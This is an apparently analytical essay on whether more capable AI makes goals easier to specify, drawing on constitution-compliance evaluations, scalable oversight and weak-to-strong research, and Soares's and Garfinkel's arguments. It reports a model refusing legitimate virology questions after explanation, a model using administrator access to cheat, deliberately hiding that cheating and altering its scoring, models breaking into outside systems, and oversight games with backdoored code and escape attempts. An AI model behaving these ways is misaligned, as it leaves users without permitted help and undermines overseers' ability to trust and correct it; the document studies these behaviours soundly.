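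In a remark that Barnett quotes, Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted language ability like that of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before AI could match people in science generally, and that this changed some of his models of AI. Yudkowsky had expressed the older expectation in 2010, when he praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence of English. Barnett guesses that the two men expected AI to understand language only just before it became as capable as people, too late for that understanding to help with alignment.

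The order in which an AI system gains abilities affects how hard it is to specify its goals, even if the abilities at the end are the same. Imagine two systems that can both do any scientific or linguistic work a person can. The first learned science before language. While it was becoming dangerous, its developers had to express its goals in code or numerical rewards and could not discuss them with it. The second learned language years earlier, while it was still weak. Its developers could write goals in English, see how it misread them and rewrite them, so they had a lot of practice by the time it became dangerous.

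So the capability level *k* in d(A | k, S) has to specify which abilities a system has and, for some purposes, the order in which it acquired them. The seed AI argument was reasonable for systems of the first kind. It overestimates how hard it is to state goals to systems of the second kind, though it may still be right about whether they will care.

### Goals written in ordinary language

Developers now take advantage of this. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of written principles. An AI, not a person, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares the documents Anthropic has used since. The 2022 constitution had fewer than 350 words. A more substantial one followed half a year later, for the first Claude Anthropic released, and the current one, from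 2026, arranges its values in a hierarchy.

In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an OpenAI researcher likens the 2026 constitution to a letter in which Anthropic tries to pass on wisdom and advice to Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec contains more explicit rules, such as a requirement that the model follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with an instruction from a higher authority. The researcher reports that the two companies' leading models behave much alike despite this difference.

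More capable models have not obviously reduced the work of specifying goals. Reaching a given level of precision probably takes less work than it used to, but developers now want more precision. A model that can follow a long argument lets its developer include reasons, exceptions and hard cases, and developers have used this freedom to say more. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 572 separate obligations from the Model Spec and Claude's constitution.

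The documents seem clear enough for a capable reader. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, answered 240 questions about what a constitution requires, with the text available. It got 98.3% right, including all those in the hardest group. Much smaller models that the researchers had trained themselves scored about 67%. The setups differed, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of capability. The questions also had to have a correct answer, which many real conflicts between principles may lack. Still, unclear wording usually isn't the reason a model fails to follow such a document.

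### Whether stronger models follow the documents better

Knowing what a document requires is easier than following it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited models against their own makers' published documents. An automated system turned the text into test cases, and other models judged the answers. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Claude's constitution.

OpenAI has since published figures for several generations of its models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7.

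| Model | Answers that comply with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 Thinking does slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. The improvement also has causes other than capability. OpenAI changed the Model Spec after it had trained the older models, so they were tested against a version they had not been trained on. The largest gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, almost 30 points, is in the section that requires the model to do its best work. A more capable model will do better work whether or not it has become more inclined to follow the document.

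The conversations are simple, everyday ones. Rhodes and Singer also test the models under pressure, using four prompts for each rule that range from a plain request to an attempt to make the model break it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's compliance fell by 0.213 between the plain requests and the hostile ones, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did slightly better under pressure. Judges from Google and OpenAI gave scores that differed by up to 0.22 for a single model, but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

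Rhodes and Singer conclude that compliance doesn't follow capability. Part of their evidence is that Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.806 on the Model Spec, against 0.669 for GPT-4o. That comparison is weak, because Haiku 4.5 is more than a year newer and a small model is not necessarily less capable. Their results for GPT-5.5 allow a better comparison, because it came out after Haiku 4.5 and is surely more capable. GPT-5.5 broke 31.7% of the strictest rules in the Model Spec, down from 41.5% for GPT-4o. But Haiku and Sonnet broke only 22.0% and 23.2% of the same rules, even though OpenAI wrote them for its own models. How a developer trains its models apparently matters more here than how capable they are.

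One document can also be easier to obey than another. Every model in the study did better on Claude's constitution than on the Model Spec, including Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no connection to either, which scored 12.3 points higher. So a high score may mean that the goals are easy to meet, or that the test covers only the parts that read like rules. A human expert reviewed a sample of passages from the two documents that the researchers had excluded, and thought more than half should have counted as obligations. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research group, argues that developers should report how well their models comply, but warns that the pressure to look good could lead them to write vaguer documents or leave out whatever is hard to achieve.

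Anthropic's own tests show improvement, though not a steady one. In April 2026, it scored Claude Mythos Preview on 15 aspects of the constitution, using about 1,000 synthetic conversations per model. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the results, the model beat all three earlier Claude models on eight aspects and was statistically tied with the best of them on the other seven. Anthropic also describes failures in opposite directions. The model kept refusing to discuss published virology research after the user explained the legitimate reason, but it gave way to persistent questions about whether its values were really its own. The grader was another Claude model, which may favour answers that resemble its own reasoning.

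The pattern is less clear in later releases. Anthropic found about as much misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as in the earlier Opus 4.8. Opus 5 then did better than both in Anthropic's audit and scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution, although it is much weaker than Mythos 5.1 on almost every cybersecurity test Anthropic reports. Kaplan compared four Claude models and found that those with stronger pre-training behaved better. This comes closer to isolating the effect of capability, but four models are too few to settle the matter.

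One experiment gives some hope that a model's knowledge of values can carry over to its behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it as an agent that faced a dilemma itself and could act on it with tools. Its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, although none of the training had involved acting. Knowing values and caring about them may therefore be less separate in practice than they appeared in the 2023 exchange, at least when training deliberately connects them. However, the result covers only one kind of test, and Claude models that Anthropic had trained with a full constitution still broke into outside systems later in the year.

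### When a written goal becomes a score

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the evidence mixed on whether greater capability makes goal misspecification easier or harder to address. Goal misspecification here means problems with the feedback or other inputs that developers use to make a system behave as intended.

Some researchers are optimistic, partly because human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, such as offensive answers, and partly because AI can already help people give feedback faster or more accurately. But people find it harder to judge work on more complex tasks, and more capable systems seem more likely, at least in some settings, to find behaviour that is rewarded by mistake. In one study, people with too little time rated an AI's summaries, and the AI learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented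 quotations.

The experts reach the same conclusion about goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from correct feedback. More varied training examples usually help. But a system that can tell when people are watching could learn to behave well only then, which a less capable system can't do.

The corresponding section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't repeat the word "mixed". It still cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback, and adds that it is unclear whether current research will be enough as capability grows. It also describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. This account is gloomier, but a change of emphasis between two surveys is weak evidence that the balance has shifted, especially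 since the later one also lists ways AI might help with oversight.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview include an example of what the experts worry about. The model's task was to train a smaller model on some data and submit predictions. Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code, and built predictors that were unfairly accurate. It then decided that an error of almost zero would look suspicious, so it submitted a version with a larger error that still relied on cheating. A much weaker model couldn't have found the answers, and might not have thought to hide the cheating.

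Anthropic searched 1,000 transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview was holding back, and staff examined the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that a grader had flagged. In four of them, the model found a way to cheat but decided against it on ethical grounds, even though this sometimes meant scoring zero. In two others it thought it over and cheated anyway, and in another two it altered the scoring system to give itself perfect marks. The ability to find a flaw in a score can therefore vary separately from the willingness to use it, though these counts don't measure how often the model cheats.

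Most of the evidence that capable models make goals easier to specify concerns goals written in words, while most of the evidence against it concerns goals expressed as scores. A more capable model understands written instructions better, so developers can tell it more with less effort. It is also better at finding unintended ways to score well, so any score used to train it needs to contain fewer mistakes. Developers can't get the first effect without the second, because a constitution has to enter training somehow, and one way is for a model to rank answers by how well they fit it. The constitution's effect then depends on how well that grader applies it. If the bookkeeping agent's owners write an excellent policy on refunds, but a grader enforces it by checking whether each refusal comes with a plausible reason, a capable agent will learn to give plausible reasons whether or not its refusals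 follow the policy.

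## Whether goals and capability can be told apart

Anyone who asks whether capability makes goals easier to specify assumes that a system's goals and its capability are distinct. Some researchers doubt that developers can work on the two separately, and others doubt that an observer can tell them apart. If either group is right, it would be hard to say whether capability or goal specification is more difficult.

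### Possible combinations and actual development

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" he means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which turns all matter into them, including people.

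In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against two objections. One is that skill at moral reasoning comes with general reasoning skill, so a superintelligence would realise that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung replies, much as Bensinger did, that it might realise this and not care, since adopting a better goal would normally mean making fewer paperclips.

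The other objection relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence knows them, it would then be motivated to act on them. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. It implies that a machine which says "killing is wrong" and then kills everyone didn't mean what it said, but it doesn't rule out such a machine.

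These replies seem right, but they concern only which combinations are possible. Comparing the difficulty of making a system capable with the difficulty of giving it goals also assumes that these are separate processes. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this assumption the process orthogonality thesis and thinks it is mostly false. It could be false even if Bostrom's thesis is true, just as feeding a child changes both height and weight even though adults of almost any height can have almost any weight.

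### Garfinkel's house-cleaning robot

Interviewed by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel objects to a picture in which AI systems steadily become more intelligent while people try to work out, before a deadline, which goals to give them.

Garfinkel's simplest example is a thermostat. Its maker fits a metal strip that expands as it warms and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes the thermostat act as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady, and also enables it to do so. Nobody supplies the goal in a later step. Garfinkel says much the same of Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its programmers wrote rules and search procedures that made it act as if it wanted to win and also made it good at winning. A system trained by reinforcement learning starts out behaving almost randomly, and the same feedback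 gradually gives it both something like a goal and the competence to pursue it.

Deep Blue is the least convincing of these examples. Garfinkel later conceded that a minus sign somewhere in its code might turn it into a program that tries to lose, and is perhaps fairly good at it. How far goals can be separated from capability seems to depend on the design. A program that searches for high-scoring moves can search for low-scoring ones instead, but a network that has learned directly which move to make may have no separate part that holds the goal.

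The house-cleaning robot is a better example because it shows why the entanglement matters. Suppose developers train a robot in simulation and reward it for removing dust. It will throw out valuable objects that are dusty and rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. The developers can add a reward term for throwing out the right things, but they will struggle to specify in code which things those are. Some other method may work, such as learning from people's feedback or from watching a person clean. Researchers were developing such methods to make AI safer, but Garfinkel points out that without them there is no useful cleaner at all, since nobody will put the dust-removing robot in their home.

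If Garfinkel is right, developers can't finish the robot's capability first and then turn to its goals. Progress on conveying goals would then limit how quickly useful systems appear, so there is less reason to fear that developers will build capable systems before anyone knows how to direct them. Lempel asked whether this was true only because a cleaner does one narrow job. Garfinkel didn't think so, because developers can keep adding jobs, such as shopping and answering email, and he saw no point at which giving the robot goals and making it capable would become separate projects.

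This has proved partly true of language models, which developers made widely useful partly by training them on human feedback, one of the methods Garfinkel had in mind. But pre-training gives a model a lot of ability before anyone tries to make it pursue anything in particular, and a developer can then train copies of one base model to behave quite differently. Creating capability and specifying goals are therefore more separate processes for language models than for thermostats, though a base model still isn't a finished product that only needs a goal.

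### Good enough to deploy

Garfinkel grants an objection to his own argument, that developers may learn to convey goals well enough to make a system useful but not well enough to make it safe. He calls this an "unhappy valley" and illustrates it with an AI that plans cities. A city plan can look sensible for years before people notice what is wrong with it, whereas anyone can see that a robot is tearing up the sofa. The planner might therefore seem to have the right goals when it has only roughly the right ones. Its developers need a usable product, so they would work on conveying goals only until the planner was useful.

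He also allows that someone who wants to cause destruction might keep training a system that everyone else would abandon. A system with acceptable goals can still do harm by accident, as a human cleaner can set fire to a house.

Mythos 5 suggests that the valley is real, because Anthropic released the more usable of its two versions, which had not gone through the exercises in respecting limits. In this case, making the model more useful conflicted with making it respect limits. The entanglement that Garfinkel describes guarantees only as much alignment as users demand, and users mostly notice failures that harm them.

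This also means his argument undermines rankings only where they compare making a system capable with conveying a goal well enough to use the system, because nobody can do one without the other. Conveying a goal well enough for the system to be safe takes further work, which may still be separate from capability and may be harder.

### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Soares argued in 2022 that an AI will at some point become able to work well in areas far from its training, such as bioengineering, and that its alignment will not carry over with its abilities. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

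His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led human ancestors to leave more descendants, and it gave them a taste for food and sex. These tastes worked well enough while nobody could think about reproduction in the abstract. Once people could, they still wanted food and sex for their own sake rather than for their genes, and they invented condoms. Their abilities extended to building rockets, which evolution had never selected for, but their desires no longer matched what it had favoured.

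Soares says that good capabilities form an "attractor well". Accurate beliefs and sound planning are useful for any goal, so many kinds of training teach them. But a system can learn both and still have almost any goal, and nothing similar pulls its goals towards the ones its developers intended. Greater capability may also weaken whatever alignment the system has. A good planner with nearly any goal will conclude that it can't achieve that goal if it is switched off, which conflicts with any training to accept being switched off.

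Soares imagines a company whose AI follows goals stated in English, lets its operators remove it from video games, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, whatever the AI learned about forming accurate beliefs still works, but the AI starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives people if that helps.

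Garfinkel and Soares disagree less than they seem to. Garfinkel argues that goals and competence take shape together during training. Soares expects them to diverge afterwards, in situations that training did not cover. The two writers also use "goal" differently. For Garfinkel, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps explain its behaviour, so the goal can't be very different from what the system appears to be doing. Soares uses the word for what the system's planning aims at, which may not show until the system has new options.

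They did make different predictions about unfamiliar situations. In 2020, Garfinkel observed that AI systems in new environments tended to become incompetent or random. For example, a car that had learned on good roads might veer off an icy one. He noted that the risk would be greater if systems instead competently pursued the wrong goal, as some researchers expected. The security incidents of 2026 are closer to what those researchers expected. The Claude models' hacking skills worked on real organisations but their restraint did not, so in that limited sense capability generalised further than alignment.

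But the models were pursuing the task they had been given, not an alien goal. Alignment can also generalize, as it did when Anthropic's training on ethical advice improved a model's conduct as an agent. And models have become far more capable since 2022 without the sudden collapse in alignment that Soares described. He said that seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn could change his mind, but he couldn't say in advance which thresholds, so it is hard to know how much this progress should count against his view. The evidence so far fits the weaker claim that capability and alignment both generalize, but alignment does so less reliably. It is still unclear whether that difference grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

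### A chess player who keeps losing

The incidents were easier to interpret because Anthropic knew what the models had been asked to do and could rerun them. From behaviour alone, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent lacks ability or has a different goal.

A chess player who loses every game may be weak, or may be trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour wouldn't be enough to tell these explanations apart.

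They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, a rule that says what the agent does in every situation, and has to find a pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function at all, there is a planner that produces the observed policy. In particular, if −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

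$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so reversing both the agent's goals and its way of pursuing them leaves its behaviour unchanged. The table applies their constructions to the chess player. All five explanations predict the same move in every position.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To lose | By making the moves that a weak player would make in trying to win |
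| Nothing | By following a fixed rule, whatever the rewards |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly these moves | As badly as possible |

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the last three, though most people would reject them at once because they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the behaviour also determines it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Adding "and wants nothing" or "and wants to do exactly this" to the policy takes only a few more lines of code, so the contrived explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Wanting to lose is also about as simple as wanting to win, since it only requires adding minus signs.

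The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the contrived ones, because it has to describe people's biases exactly. For example, it would have to include the fact that people will pay more or less for goods depending on irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was very short.

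If the chess player wins after being offered $1,000 for a win, most people will conclude that the earlier losses were deliberate. This is a good inference, but it assumes that the player wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the player would respond to such an offer, and the five explanations can still account for that response. The observer needs an assumption about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions.

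Developers may still be able to learn an AI's goals, because the theorem concerns behaviour alone, and they also know how they trained the system and can examine its internal activity. But knowing how a system was trained isn't enough to rule out that it learned a different goal from the one it was trained on. Anyone examining the network also has to make some assumption about which activity represents a goal.

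The chess player's case has a practical counterpart in "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success is also becoming a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because being helpful may serve a system's bad goals. The study therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour, and describes itself as a first step.

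### Testing ability and willingness separately

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by making an assumption. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities towards a given goal. The researchers measure the model's abilities on subtasks, then check whether it does as well on the whole task as those abilities would allow.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent finds the right invoice 95% of the time and, given the right invoice, pays the correct amount 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it should succeed at the whole job about 90% of the time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, then under this approach it isn't making full use of its abilities. The study found that most models were not fully goal-directed.

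Comparing a model's performance on a full task with its performance on the subtasks is better than treating every failure as a lack of ability. But combining the steps may itself be a skill, in which case some of the shortfall is a lack of capability. A model that also held back on the subtasks would appear to be doing its best. The method assumes that models show their real abilities in small tests, which is reasonable for most models today but is in doubt when someone suspects sandbagging.

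### Safety tests that measure capability

Another approach is to compare many models and see whether those that do better on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this separately for 26 chat models and 27 base models. They used a standard statistical method to combine each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into the single score that accounted for as much of the variation as possible. For the chat models, this capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse order.

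The table gives some of the results for chat models. Ren and colleagues arranged the scores so that higher always means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Not discriminating in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
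| Resisting human-written attempts to get around safety training | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the answer the user prefers (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. So about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were hard to distinguish from tests of capability. A company could train a larger model, get a better score on these benchmarks and announce an improvement in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

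They also show how a better measure can separate two things that a common one mixes. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the truth, with lower scores being better. If *c* is the confidence a model states and *a* is how often it is right when it states that confidence, the score for whether its answers are right is the average of

$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term of the Brier score measures errors in confidence, and the second gets smaller as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while one that is right 95% of the time and always claims 85% is badly calibrated but scores about 0.06 (lower is better). Comparing models by the Brier score therefore mostly compares their accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between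 the two, which fell to 20.1% when they used only the error in confidence.

The ethics results fit the distinction between knowing people's values and caring about them. More capable models knew more about morality, but behaved no better in the games and were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurements, and two benchmarks of behaviour are too few to establish it.

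The data don't fully support their conclusions about separation. They describe the results for the games and for sycophancy as low correlations, but −66.8% is a strong negative correlation. If greater capability makes sycophancy worse, the two are not separable, even though the test clearly measures something other than capability. The comparison also can't establish causation, because companies that spend more on computing may also spend more on safety training. In addition, the best models in the sample, such as Llama-3 70B, are weak by current standards.

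Ren and colleagues list the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment among "dubious intuitive arguments", and conclude from the correlations that many distinctions between alignment and capability make no real difference. But Soares, who makes this claim, predicted that models would do better on alignment tests as they became more capable, and that this would give people false confidence. We should therefore expect high correlations on ordinary questions if either view is right. To test whether capabilities generalize further, researchers would have to compare how well alignment and capability hold up in situations unlike those in training.

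### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compare mistakes instead of models. They ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

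Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. For example, suppose a company owes a supplier $100. An agent that pays $90 every time has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. An agent that pays $80 half the time and $120 the other half is right on average, so all of its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 100%.

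Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may just mean the question was harder, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The half with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the other half, but their errors were less consistent.

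The effect of size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Averaging can therefore correct an erratic agent but not one that is consistently wrong, and it helps little with actions that can't be undone.

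In an experiment that directly compares learning a goal with learning to pursue it, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. If that held generally, it would suggest that competence is harder to instil than goals, contrary to what Soares expects.

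There are good reasons not to generalize from it. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, points out that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smaller networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't find it, not because they had a different goal. Similarly, the agent that always pays $90 may be cheating the supplier or applying a discount that has expired. Consistent mistakes are not necessarily mistakes about goals, so the method doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The imitation task also made the goal unusually easy to learn, because every training example showed a step towards it.

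RobertM also objects that error-incoherence is only the proportion of a model's error that is inconsistent. A model that almost never makes a mistake can score very high if its few mistakes are inconsistent, and it would still be dangerous if it had the wrong goal. Anthropic's blog post about the research said that failures on harder tasks were increasingly dominated by incoherence "rather than systematic misalignment". Replying to RobertM, one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead, but still predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently.

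The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, but it too has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can support more of a question's possible answers than a short one can. The variation would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, which roughly correspond to failures of inner and outer alignment. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful outer failure, since a science question has a correct answer. This is the most important limit on using their results to compare goals with capability. They worry that outer failure will come to dominate where the objective is badly specified, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one. So even if their results hold for much stronger models,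 bad goal specification could still come to cause a larger share of failures.

Changing something and seeing whether the mistake goes away may be more informative. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes this for agents that take a harmful action. The proposed changes are to repeat the relevant warning just before the action, in case the agent has lost track of it, and to give the agent a way to ask for more information, in case it never had any. Only failures that persist after both changes would count as failures of values. The paper predicts that few would, but reports no results. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, which used the same idea, clearer evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. If what it wrote reflected what it believed, this suggests that the problem was more with its goals than with its understanding.

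## How oversight depends on the capability of the models

Anthropic could investigate the Mythos 5 incident because its staff understood what the model had done. Oversight becomes harder when a model does work that its overseers can't follow, but more capable models are also better at checking work. So the claim that oversight gets harder as AI becomes more capable is too vague to assess unless one specifies whether the model being overseen or the model doing the checking is becoming more capable.

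Oversight gets harder if the company with the bookkeeping agent upgrades the agent but not its checking software, and easier if it upgrades only the checker. The company will probably upgrade both, perhaps to the same model. The effect on oversight then depends on which role benefits more from the extra capability, and on whether the agent and the checker have the same blind spots.

Researchers call the supervision of systems that may surpass their supervisors "scalable oversight". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported encouraging early evidence. People who chatted with an unreliable language model while working on difficult questions did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. So the people and the model must each have contributed something, which may stop being true once a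 model knows everything its overseer knows and much more.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when supervisors have to train a model that knows more than they do. Superhuman models weren't available, so the experiment used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

They train the small model on correct answers to some task and have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes. They train a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do. The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, compares the three results:

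$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 75%, and the same model trained on correct answers 80%. Training on the weak labels recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

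The PGR can be above 0 even though training rewards the strong model for copying its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues explain that the strong model has already learned a lot about the task in pre-training, so the labels only have to draw out what it knows. For example, if a junior clerk marks invoices as honest or suspicious and gets a quarter of them wrong, a model that already understands fraud may learn to detect fraud rather than predict the clerk's labels.

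On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2. Also rewarding GPT-4 for confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. No method worked everywhere, and results were especially poor for reward models, which is worrying because reinforcement learning from human preferences depends on them.

The experiments probably also make the problem look too easy. GPT-4's pre-training data included a great deal of human-level work, but nobody has written superhuman work to train a superhuman model on. Such a model will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, so it could learn to imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could learn to imitate a small model's.

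The shortfall can also grow while the PGR stays good. In the example above, the trained model ends up 5 points below what it could achieve. If the ceiling were 100% instead of 80%, the same PGR of 0.75 would leave it 10 points below. Computing the PGR also requires correct answers, which the overseers of a superhuman model won't have.

The supervisor's quality still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on weak-to-strong training and traces them mainly to the weak model's errors and the training objective. A strong model that trains too long on the weak model's labels begins to learn the errors in them as well.

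### How far behind an overseer can fall

A model in these experiments has no reason to resist its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which one model, the "Houdini", tries to defeat another, the "Guard". They played Guards against Houdinis of many different strengths and gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. With ratings of E_G for the Guard and E_H for the Houdini, the Guard's chance of winning is

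$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines to the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

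| Game | What the Guard has to do | What happens as general capability grows | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer in a group of players | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the Houdini put in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
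| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about level | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random will be right 50% of the time, and debate does not look like a success when compared with that baseline.

The estimates already allow for overseeing in steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each step independently has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that ten steps all succeed is about 60%. The best number of steps depends on the game. Where Houdinis have the advantage over equally capable Guards, adding steps doesn't seem to help.

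The fitted lines also make it possible to separate two effects of capability. Let *g* be the overseer's general rating, Δ the amount by which the overseen model's general rating exceeds it, and *m*_G and *m*_H the rating points that Guards and Houdinis gain in the game for each point of general rating. The Houdini's lead in the game is then

$$E_H - E_G = c + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H\,\Delta$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the game. A wider gap helps the Houdini whenever *m*_H is above zero. But raising both models together helps the Guard if *m*_G is greater than *m*_H. Suppose *m*_G is 1, *m*_H is 0.5, and the two models start out equal in both general rating and skill at the game. Making the Houdini 400 points more capable reduces the Guard's chance from 50% to 24%. If both models then gain another 400 points, the chance returns to 50%.

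In three of the four games, Guards gained more from added capability than Houdinis did, so oversight got easier as both became more capable, as long as the capability gap between them stayed the same. Anyone who ranks oversight as the fastest-growing problem is therefore making an assumption about that gap, and should state it.

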